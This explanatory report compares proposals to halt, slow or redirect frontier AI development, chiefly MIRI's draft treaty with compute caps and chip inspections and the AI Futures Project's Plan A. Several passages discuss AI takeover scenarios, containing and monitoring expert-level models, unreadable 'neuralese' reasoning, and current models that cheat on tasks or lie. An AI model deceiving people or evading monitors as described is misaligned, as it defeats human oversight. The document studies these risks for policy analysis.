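# Redirecting AI development versus halting it: what a desirable alternative would require

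## Stopping, slowing and redirecting a technology

People who worry about where a technology is heading can try to stop its development, slow it down, or redirect the effort to a different line of work. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), they often use one phrase for all three. A call to "stop AI" can mean switching off the systems already in use, ending work on more capable systems while keeping the existing ones in service, or ending one kind of AI work while another grows.

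Rodriguez (2026) pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if companies stopped building more powerful AI tomorrow, the public would go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as before. She observed that many people who hear "slow down AI" instead imagine ChatGPT being shut down. The dispute is mostly about what companies should be allowed to build next.

Proposals for slowing or redirecting AI development differ widely. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation for the most advanced models. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), but wanted developers to steer it and to slow down enough to do so safely. Greg Casar, a Democratic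 congressman, replied that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, which would permanently halt development of that class of systems. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed to keep building smarter systems under an adjustable limit on how far they may outstrip people.

### What AI developers build

Developers train a modern AI model by running text and other data through a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changing those numbers a little at a time so that the network predicts the data better. Using the trained model is called inference.

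Both stages consume computing power, which engineers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for training is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data thus takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference takes roughly two FLOP per parameter per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens costs this model about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, some thirty billion times less than its training did. Billions of answers add up, of course. But the gap helps to explain why lawmakers could restrict training and leave everyday use alone, and why many proposals include a compute cap, a legal limit on the computation that a developer may use to train or run a system. A cap limits an input and not the ability that comes out. Rodriguez compares it to limiting a car's fuel, which works until engineers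 build a more efficient engine.

A general model uses the same parameters for many kinds of task, such as translating, writing programs and answering medical questions. A narrow model does one job, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions itself, for instance by writing a program, running it, reading the error message and trying again. Developers usually make agents by giving a general model access to tools, but a designer can have either generality or agency without the other.

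Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Journalists sometimes merge the last two, as in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*, which defines superintelligence as self-improving. The difference matters to lawmakers because proposals target different things. Casar wants to outlaw superintelligence, whereas Amodei floated delaying recursive self-improvement, with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

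AI self-improvement also comes in degrees. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how coding changed at the company. Staff at first wrote all their code themselves. From 2023 they copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they let agents write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files. Anthropic treated full self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, as something that could happen but had not happened yet.

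The partial form was well advanced by 2026. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In the autumn, Rodriguez reported OpenAI's estimate that its agents did about three days of work for every day its human researchers worked. She also reported that Astra, the model OpenAI released in September, could find previously unknown security flaws in software that billions of people use. The first two claims come from companies describing their own operations, and they measure the volume of work, which is a poor guide to the quality of the research.

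### What a trajectory is

The idea that a technology has a direction as well as a speed owes much to the economist Giovanni Dosi. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, Dosi (1982) drew on the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who had argued that scientists in a settled field share a paradigm, a common picture of which problems matter and how to attack them. Dosi proposed that engineers have something similar. A trajectory is the direction in which they advance a technology within such a paradigm: which problems they build it to solve, which methods they use and how they measure success.

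The measure of success is the easiest of these to overlook. *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009) gives the example of the thermionic valve, the glass tube that controlled current in early radios and computers. Engineers improved valves by working on heat loss, vacuum, size and reliability. Once solid-state components arrived, heat loss mattered less and miniaturisation much more, so the measure of improvement changed. Civil and military aircraft followed separate trajectories at the same time, each with steady improvement in the trade-offs between power, take-off weight, cruising speed and range.

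The present trajectory of AI fits this description fairly well. The leading companies aim at general ability, they pursue it largely by training models with more computing power, and they have their own yardsticks. One is perplexity, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. If a model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at each of N places in a text, then

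perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

Critics of AI companies often object more to how the companies measure progress than to the technology itself. Elmore and De Simone, of the campaign group PauseAI US, give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door in mid-air. The aircraft was recent and very complex, which is one kind of progress, but safety is the first thing people want from progress in aircraft.

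Dosi's concept has limits as a guide to policy. He could offer no model for predicting or engineering a paradigm, according to the STEPS Centre's summary of *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, although he held that economic and institutional forces influence which one succeeds. Analysts identify trajectories by plotting past performance, and they can draw the boundaries widely or narrowly. For example, Amodei's writing on "steering" covers safeguards against misuse, careful training and better ways of looking inside a model, all of which change how a company builds general models. On a strict reading, these are corrections within the present trajectory, because a new one would need a different problem, method or measure of success.

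### Speed and direction

A halt stops development of a class of systems, either permanently or until developers meet a stated condition. A conditional halt is usually called a pause. A slowdown keeps development on the same trajectory but limits its speed. An example at one company is Anthropic's decision, reported by Common Dreams, to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Redirection, or switching tracks, moves money, talent and computing power from one trajectory to another, with or without a ban on the first.

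A pause can last for a set time or until certain conditions are met. The open letter of March 2023, mentioned in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elmore and De Simone instead list conditions that might have to be met before work on superintelligence resumes, including trustworthy national and global institutions and broad consent, for example through a global referendum. A pause with a fixed date can expire before anyone has solved the problem that prompted it, while one with demanding conditions may become permanent.

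Safety checkpoints can either slow AI development or halt it. In Rodriguez's version, companies carry on until a model shows a dangerous capability, and must then prove that they can keep the model under control before they make it more powerful. A company that already has the proof loses almost no time, while one without it might wait for years. Nobody can predict the delay from the text of such a rule, because it depends on how hard the proof turns out to be.

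Speed and direction remain separate choices all the same. Dosi and Nelson call every advance along an existing trajectory "normal", however big or fast it is, and keep the term "radical innovation" for changes of paradigm. Other technologies supply an example of each combination:

- Same direction, fast: chip makers doubled the density of transistors on a chip every two to three years.
- Same direction, slow: drug makers must run staged trials on people before they may sell a new medicine, which adds years without changing what their chemists are looking for.
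- New direction, fast: Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor in 1947, and by the early 1960s designers of new computers had largely abandoned the valve.
- New direction, slow: the Royal Navy began to use steam vessels in the 1820s, but its first ocean-going battleship without sails, HMS *Devastation*, entered service only in 1873.

Slowing the development of general models does not by itself produce another kind of AI. Someone who wants a different kind may well want it developed as quickly as possible.

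### Restriction and support

Redirection usually has two parts, a restriction on one line of work and support for another. For example, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons, which destroy the ozone layer, and a few years later its members set up a fund to help poorer countries adopt substitutes. Governments can also use either part alone. Germany guaranteed generous prices for solar electricity from 2000 while letting its coal plants keep running, and many countries ban human cloning without funding an alternative.

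The same holds for AI. Casar's summary of his bill contains only a restriction. Differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones, can work through support alone. A plan that more than two dozen researchers published in October 2026 has elements of both. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that manufacturers would stop, for perhaps ten years, making chips that can train new frontier models, and would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models. This would redirect the chip industry but pause AI itself, because it would not create any new kind of model.

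Restriction alone leaves engineers, investors and data centres looking for the next most profitable thing that the law allows, and this need not be the thing that the lawmakers had in mind. Support alone has to contend with the head start of the older technology. Dosi and Nelson report that in many industries unit costs follow a power law,

p = α × X^β,

where p is the cost per unit, X is everything the industry has produced so far, and α and β are constants for the technology, with β below zero. If β is −0.32, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by about a fifth. An established technology is therefore cheap partly because so many people have already bought it, and its rivals are dear because few have. This is one source of path dependence, the way early choices shape later ones. A subsidy can pay for the newcomer's expensive first years. The curve comes from manufactured goods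 such as aircraft and light bulbs, though, and it would be rash to assume that a new method of AI research gets cheaper on the same schedule.

### The seven parts of a specification

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that a good future probably requires the whole industry to depart from what he called the "default path", Common Dreams reported. Many people could agree with that while disagreeing with everything else in each other's plans, so proposals need to be specified before they can be compared. This report uses a working specification with seven parts, which was made for this comparison and is not an established standard.

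1. The goal. If a proposal's backers name none, nobody can judge later whether it worked.
2. What developers may build and what they may not. Companies cannot plan, and governments cannot legislate, around a general mood of caution.
3. The test that separates permitted systems from forbidden ones. A ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control" is only an intention until an inspector can apply it to a particular model.
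4. The builders' incentives. Engineers and investors will stay where the money is, so the backers have to explain what would make the alternative worth building.
5. Enforcement. When nobody checks, the companies that obey a rule lose customers and researchers to those that ignore it.
6. Who decides. Hard cases will come up, and if no one has the authority to settle them the companies will settle them for themselves.
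7. When the rules change. Methods improve quickly, and a limit that made sense in one year may catch harmless systems or miss dangerous ones a few years later.

To keep people in control of the future, OpenAI's statement proposes letting developers build smarter AI within limits. They could not pass successive capability thresholds without adequate safeguards, or exceed a limit on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Perplexity, alongside other evaluations, would serve as the test, and at the first threshold companies would have to show above all that people can still monitor their models. Shared standards would keep more careful companies from losing ground, which partly answers the question about incentives. The limits would change as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. OpenAI did not name an inspector, a penalty or a perplexity value for the first threshold.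 It also did not specify who would decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, writing only that society must answer that question.

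## The case for halting first and choosing a direction later

OpenAI's proposal assumes that developers can work out adequate safeguards as they go along. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, doubts this. MIRI focused on technical AI safety research for most of its history, then turned mainly to policy and public communication from 2023. Its staff hold that nobody can yet build superintelligence safely or knows how long it will take to learn how. They conclude that the world first needs the ability to stop, and can decide afterwards what to build.

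### Why stop before choosing

The case for halting first starts from the problem of alignment, which is giving an AI system goals that its makers would endorse. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that training sets a model's parameters automatically, so engineers never write its goals down and cannot edit them afterwards. Developers have not solved alignment even for current models. Users can still talk them into answers that the companies try to block, and the models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie. Scher and colleagues expect a superintelligence to be far harder to align, and people might have no chance to correct a mistake.

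These failures show that developers have imperfect control over today's models, but they do not establish MIRI's prediction that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Experts differ widely about that prediction. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. MIRI's staff reply that a 10 per cent chance is far too high.

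Waiting until the danger is closer is risky, according to Scher and colleagues, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Once a developer has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, governments have to police its everyday use as well as the training of new models, which is much more intrusive. By then, chips will also have spread to more places.

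Some AI companies hope to have AI systems solve the alignment problem. Scher and colleagues object that the first systems capable of alignment research may not be good enough to solve it, while more capable ones would do more damage if misaligned. This is a good reason not to rely on the plan alone, but it doesn't show that the plan would fail, and its chances of success may depend a lot on how slowly and openly the companies proceed.

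### The four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rates each on four dangers: people losing control of AI, terrorists or reckless people misusing it, great powers going to war over it, and the world getting stuck with a bad regime or bad values.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
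|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, in which companies run AI development and governments mostly don't intervene. Barnett and Scher expect the companies to race, foreign states to steal their models, and someone to release a very capable model for anyone to download. They doubt that defensive technology would provide enough protection, because some weapons, especially biological ones, are easier to make than to defend against. They also think Light-Touch cannot last, because governments will not leave such a militarily important technology to private companies.

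Under Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back one another's AI by threatening to attack any project that advances too far. This works only while each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it in time. Companies would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in rival states. A misjudged attack could start a war. MIRI's *Summary* adds that countries might stop racing for military advantage but still build powerful systems for profit, and lose control of one.

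In the US National Project, the American government takes charge, races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher list seven ways for this to fail: China overtakes, dangerous abilities spread to terrorists, war breaks out, the technology hits a limit, the AI is misaligned, the lead brings no decisive advantage, or someone abuses the resulting power. The project has to avoid all seven. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of avoiding each, it would succeed about one time in five (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). The 80 per cent is illustrative, but so many necessary conditions should worry the plan's supporters. MIRI doubts that even winning the race would help, because the AI systems would eventually hold the power themselves.

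MIRI's preferred scenario consists of an off switch and a halt. The off switch is the set of technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let governments shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world, and the halt follows if they use it. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an off switch would not mean shutting down all AI development, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He conceded that the political will for an agreement to stop did not yet exist. Governments could build the off switch before they agree on whether to use it.

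If they did press it, Barnett and Scher envisage a pause of months or years, possibly in the United States alone at first, and then a worldwide moratorium that might last decades. Worldwide coverage matters because, Scher and colleagues estimate, an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause in those two countries alone would gain perhaps a couple of years.

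The ratings are somewhat too favorable to the halt. Barnett and Scher mark the National Project down for the many ways it could fail, but they rate the halt roughly as if it worked and note separately that it is difficult to implement. A halt works only if Washington and Beijing agree, nearly every other country follows, inspectors find the chips, and the ban outlasts many changes of government. If it broke down after five years, it could leave a secret project in the lead.

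### The draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues set out the halt in a draft treaty that would limit AI training. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern it, and each country would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the technical rules.

| Computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
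| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with some exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

In the monitored band, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data, use only techniques from an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The ceiling is low enough that training the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take six times the computation allowed. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but since nobody can predict that before training, they limit computation and leave a wide margin.

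To stop secret training, governments would have to know where the AI chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Each country would have 120 days to find, consolidate and register its clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

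The figure of 16 fits the training limits. The time that a cluster needs for a training run is

time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved).

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and Scher and colleagues assume that developers achieve half of that. At that rate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours.

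Small clusters are also the hardest to find. Under the timetable in the draft's appendix, authorities would monitor clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those of more than 100 by day 100, but they would have two years to cover the smallest. The 120-day deadline would therefore pass well before anyone could check that countries had fully met it. New chips should be easier to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory onwards, and countries outside the agreement would normally get none.

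Inside the declared facilities, inspectors would check that operators were running existing models and not training forbidden ones. They could use cameras, measure power consumption, and repeat some of the operator's declared work. Slow cables between chips would also hinder training, which requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. Where inspectors could not be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

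A cap on computation would become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to build better AI with less computation, so Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well. Governments would ban or supervise work on better training methods for general models, on training spread over many sites, and on better AI chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. This seems manageable because Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ only roughly 5,000 technical staff. But they admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might be able to develop a different kind of AI.

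Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum. A country could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services, which the draft encourages both countries to use.

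A country under suspicion would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. The council could then demand extra monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb the facilities of a country that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country had signed the agreement. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, act proportionately, and stop once the threat was gone. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

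This brings back much of the Threat of Sabotage scenario, though inspections and agreed limits should make a misjudgement less likely. It is less clear that a nuclear power would tolerate an air strike because it had once signed such a promise. A member could also withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters.

### What people could still do, and what they would give up

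People could keep using existing models, including ChatGPT, and developers could train small models freely. Scher and colleagues would encourage AI for medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots with specific jobs. The technical body could exempt activities it judged safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even from the 10²⁴ limit.

A halt today might have to cover some uses of existing models too. Scher and colleagues left inference mostly unrestricted because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to advance AI research much. They warned that AI capable of automating a substantial part of AI development would require controls on inference as well. OpenAI estimates that its agents now do more work than its human researchers. If that is even roughly right, negotiators today would have to restrict some uses of existing models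 or switch off the strongest ones.

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would deprive the world of useful AI abilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. This invites the objection that halting AI would halt economic growth. The United States would also give up its technological lead. Verification could leak secrets, so inspectors would not be allowed to take data from a training site, and military facilities could have less intrusive checks. Rivals might well see those exceptions as ways to hide violations.

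The remaining drawback is political, because a government could turn the power to track chips and researchers against its own citizens. Scher and colleagues think the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. Whether they are right depends partly on how soon superintelligence would arrive. If it is close, the halt prevents a great concentration of power, but if it is decades away, people would live with the surveillance for a long time before it benefited them.

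### Where a halt would lead

Critics can fairly ask what the halt is for, and Barnett and Scher themselves list "Not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. Its eventual goal is superintelligence. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that he and Nate Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. Scher and colleagues start from the warning in the pair's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI therefore wants a conditional pause, unlike the permanent ban that Casar proposes.

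The condition for ending the halt is vague. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods work, strong controls on misuse are in place, and a globally monitored project can proceed with caution, but the treaty's articles include no such test. The treaty would have no end date, and the council could amend it only by consensus, so either the United States or China could prolong the halt indefinitely. A deeper problem is that researchers would have to show that their methods work on superintelligence without building it, and success with smaller models may not carry over.

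During a halt, people would still want the benefits expected from superintelligence, above all cures for disease. Yudkowsky recommends biomedical research such as gene therapy and cancer vaccines, narrow AI to speed it up, and brain preservation for those who die before the cures arrive. Barnett and Scher mention improving human intelligence, whole brain emulation (reproducing a brain's workings in a computer), and other, safer kinds of AI. They also suggest that an international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, might develop advanced AI slowly.

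Some of these proposals are much further along than others. Biomedical research and narrow AI already produce results, whereas nobody has revived a preserved human brain. Yudkowsky is confident in brain preservation partly because he thinks an AI that could offer immortality could almost surely restore a well-preserved brain. On that reasoning, brain preservation is more a way to wait for superintelligence than a replacement for it.

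Some people object to a halt because people would die during the delay whom a superintelligence could have saved. Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence built in haste would kill those same people. How much delay this justifies depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. On the very generous assumption that a safe superintelligence would immediately prevent all those deaths, removing a 10 per cent risk of extinction would save 800 million lives on average, which is about the number lost in 13 years of delay. A 50 per cent risk would justify about 67 years. So if only people alive today count, a 10 per cent risk is not enough to justify a halt of several decades. It may be more than enough for anyone who also cares about future generations, or who doubts that superintelligence would abolish death.

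Medicine built on narrow AI comes closest to an alternative trajectory. It has a problem to solve (disease), a method (specialised models) and a measure of success (patients who recover). But Scher and colleagues do little more than permit and encourage it. They explain in detail what developers may not build, how inspectors would detect violations and who would decide, but they barely address who would pay for the alternative. Governments might compensate chip owners. The draft also cites a 1990s programme that kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, but it sets up no similar fund for AI researchers.

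Some of the restrictions would even hinder work on the alternatives. Limits on better chips would hurt makers of medical AI along with everyone else. Scher and colleagues also keep open the option of restricting brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of connections between nerve cells, if such work seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Whole brain emulation would probably need those maps, and the same rule could affect researchers looking for safer kinds of AI.

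## The case for going the same way more slowly and in the open

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, shares MIRI's fear of a race to superintelligence but doubts that governments could sustain a halt for long enough. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, ended either in human extinction or in a few people holding power permanently. The sequel, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes year by year what governments should do instead, a course the group calls Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

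Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The group does not expect governments to take its advice. It gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if the plan is adopted, but recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

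### Why keep moving

Kokotajlo calls a complete shutdown Plan S. He takes it seriously, but his main objection is that it would not last. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) compares it to arms control agreements. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades and expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a halt lapsed in the same way, the race would resume where it had stopped.

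These precedents don't clearly favour Plan A. START lasted longer than the decade Plan A needs, so a long halt may not be hopeless. Plan A's members would also have to keep settling new technical disputes, whereas under a halt they would have to keep refraining from development. Kokotajlo says he would lean towards Plan S if he became convinced that such deals could last for decades.

Alexander's other reason to continue development is that some chips could be hidden. He reports the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a government hiding the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, or rapid recursive self-improvement. The hidden project would eventually overtake everyone else if they had stopped, but under Plan A the open projects could stay ahead of it.

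A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested a tougher halt, in which governments would dismantle chip factories and their equipment. Rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years, so a broken deal would not lead straight back to a race. A co-author of Plan A replied that this might be as good as the plan or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would then matter much more.

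The authors also want AI's benefits. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 85 per cent a year in the early 2030s, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and a "citizen's dividend" gives everyone an income. The case for slowing down does not depend on these extraordinary forecasts, but the political case for Plan A over a halt partly does, because rapid growth is supposed to keep voters and governments supporting the deal.

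People who don't expect superintelligence soon have little reason to want this plan. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI systems will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he hardly knew where to begin, because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who collected such responses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks Lee is wrong but accepts that anyone who sees no threat should oppose the plan.

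### How the deal would work

Plan A starts in 2029 with a pause of about six months, while the two governments set up inspections. Each declares its AI chips, gathers them in licensed data centres, and lets the other's auditors in. 80,000 Hours reports that the monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre, though Alexander says engineers need another year or two to get it ready. Most of these measures would also serve MIRI's agreement, but under Plan A companies would resume training new models once the measures were in place.

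Under the scenario's "total research transparency", companies would have to publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, along with running logs of what happens in their research data centres. Conversations with customers would stay private, as would the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced models. According to *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of the scenario, the weights would be withheld because a hidden project could use them to start an intelligence explosion and because anyone could remove the models' safeguards.

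The participating countries, called the Consortium, would decide which of the published algorithms companies may use. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would watch and object, so Kokotajlo rejects the common description of this as a global regulator. In his example, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn rapidly on the job, but the method breaks existing alignment techniques. Outsiders notice it in the logs. If the Chinese regulator declines to step in, the American government complains, then perhaps threatens tariffs, and in an extreme case destroys the data centres. A method is therefore less likely to stay in use the more it frightens other countries.

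Regulators could be slow to respond. The commenter who suggested dismantling the chip factories imagined a 200-person American agency, busy with other complaints, that learns of a risky training method only after several rivals have copied it. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow work on algorithms by more than a factor of two. Romeo Dean, a co-author, has reportedly conceded that most of the slowdown must come from regulation rather than from openness alone.

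The Consortium would try to get most of its progress from more chips and as little as possible from new algorithms. Kokotajlo argues that governments can destroy a data centre but cannot uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that making familiar models larger is only slightly more risky, whereas the techniques that kept them under control may fail on new kinds of model. Plentiful chips would let companies use safer designs that are less efficient. For example, many current models reason in written steps that people can read, known as a chain of thought. A model might think more efficiently in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people cannot read. If readable reasoning needed ten times as much computation, companies with ten times the chips could still use it.

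Production of chips and robots could still grow, but at first it could no more than quadruple each year. In the scenario, the American caps for 2032 are 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. By comparison, MIRI's agreement would put any cluster of more than 16 H100s under inspection. Without common limits, small differences in growth would upset the balance between countries. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing at 150 per cent a year and a Chinese one growing at 100 per cent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would have risen by a factor of (2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰, or about nine.

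The new chips would make a broken deal more dangerous, so the authors propose mutually assured compute destruction. Chips in new American data centres would stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. In case someone found a way round the codes, America would also build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without bombing either country's home territory. The owners would presumably wreck the chips before giving them up. One critic in Mowshowitz's collection could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on these terms, and Kokotajlo suggests finding another country that would.

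### Conditions for superintelligence

The countries would pause again in the mid-2030s, once AI was roughly as capable as the best human experts. Kokotajlo thinks companies could contain such systems even if they were not fully aligned. The data centres' connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, AI systems from other companies would monitor the models for suspicious behaviour, and teams of testers would keep trying to break the defences. Millions or billions of these systems would then work on alignment.

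In the story, the researchers happen to succeed in 2040. Alexander says people would first have to be very certain that the expert-level systems were aligned. They would then give those systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, a step that many readers dislike. Superintelligence would have to meet a higher standard, because a method that works on an expert-level system may fail on something far more capable. Alexander would wait until 2100 if meeting that standard took that long.

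Regulators would have to judge whether a company's argument for safety was good enough. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that they will approve a dangerous system by mistake, most likely in the early years. Public research would help, since rival companies would have the knowledge and motive to find the flaws. But it would still be difficult to prove that a method works on superintelligence before anyone has built one, a problem MIRI also faces. Nate Soares of MIRI expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He still sees some hope in Plan A, because the attempt might produce evidence alarming enough to persuade world leaders to stop.

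The AI Futures Project has tried out its ideas in about 100 role-playing exercises, around ten of which began with the United States and China already wanting a deal like Plan A. Those ten went much better on average, but in about two games the players limited computing power without making research public. They learned little about alignment, a new American administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another game the AI was aligned, but the American president used it to become a dictator. The exercises are useful for finding weaknesses in the plan, but the ten games are poor evidence that it would work, because they were few, the AI Futures Project organised them itself, and they skipped the hardest step, which is getting both countries to want a deal.

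### Why publish the research

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, regards total research transparency as the core of Plan A. She argues from her experience of trying to assess AI companies without it. When METR prepared a report on the risk of losing control of AI, it had to justify each question to the companies in advance. It couldn't ask them to describe their training in detail, though it could ask whether a model reasoned in neuralese, and the participating companies answered that theirs did not. Company lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a handful of people at METR could discuss everything the companies had disclosed. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

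If anyone could see what a company's own researchers see, outsiders could look for problems that nobody had thought to ask about. They could also check compliance directly, so lawmakers would not have to foresee every loophole. A company would find it harder to train secret loyalties into a system that governments and armies rely on. Kokotajlo adds that monthly inspections would leave a company free to misbehave between visits.

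Cotra argues convincingly that the present arrangement is inadequate, but less convincingly that only full publication would fix it. A permanent team of inspectors with unrestricted access could also ask open-ended questions. Cotra acknowledges that full publication would wipe out some of the world's most valuable trade secrets and lose the United States much of its lead over China, and she expects that governments will probably settle for outside auditors. Kokotajlo likewise guesses that full publication is the part of Plan A least likely to happen. Published algorithms could also help hidden projects, a risk Plan A accepts for the sake of openness.

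### What happens if the deal breaks

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares Plan A to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden structures to study it. Chips would accumulate through the 2030s, and so would algorithms that companies had published but could not use. A country that left the deal could start using both immediately.

Davidson starts from the AI Futures Project's own estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold. If computing power has grown by a factor C since 2030, then

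speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ C).

| Start of explosion | Growth in computing power since 2030 | Duration, if it would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 100-fold | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000-fold | Less than a day |

These durations extrapolate a rough rule across four orders of magnitude, so the last row is hardly a forecast. They also don't account for the banned algorithms, which would shorten the times further. By the late 2030s, more companies and countries could carry out such a sprint, and each would have reason to fear that another might go first.

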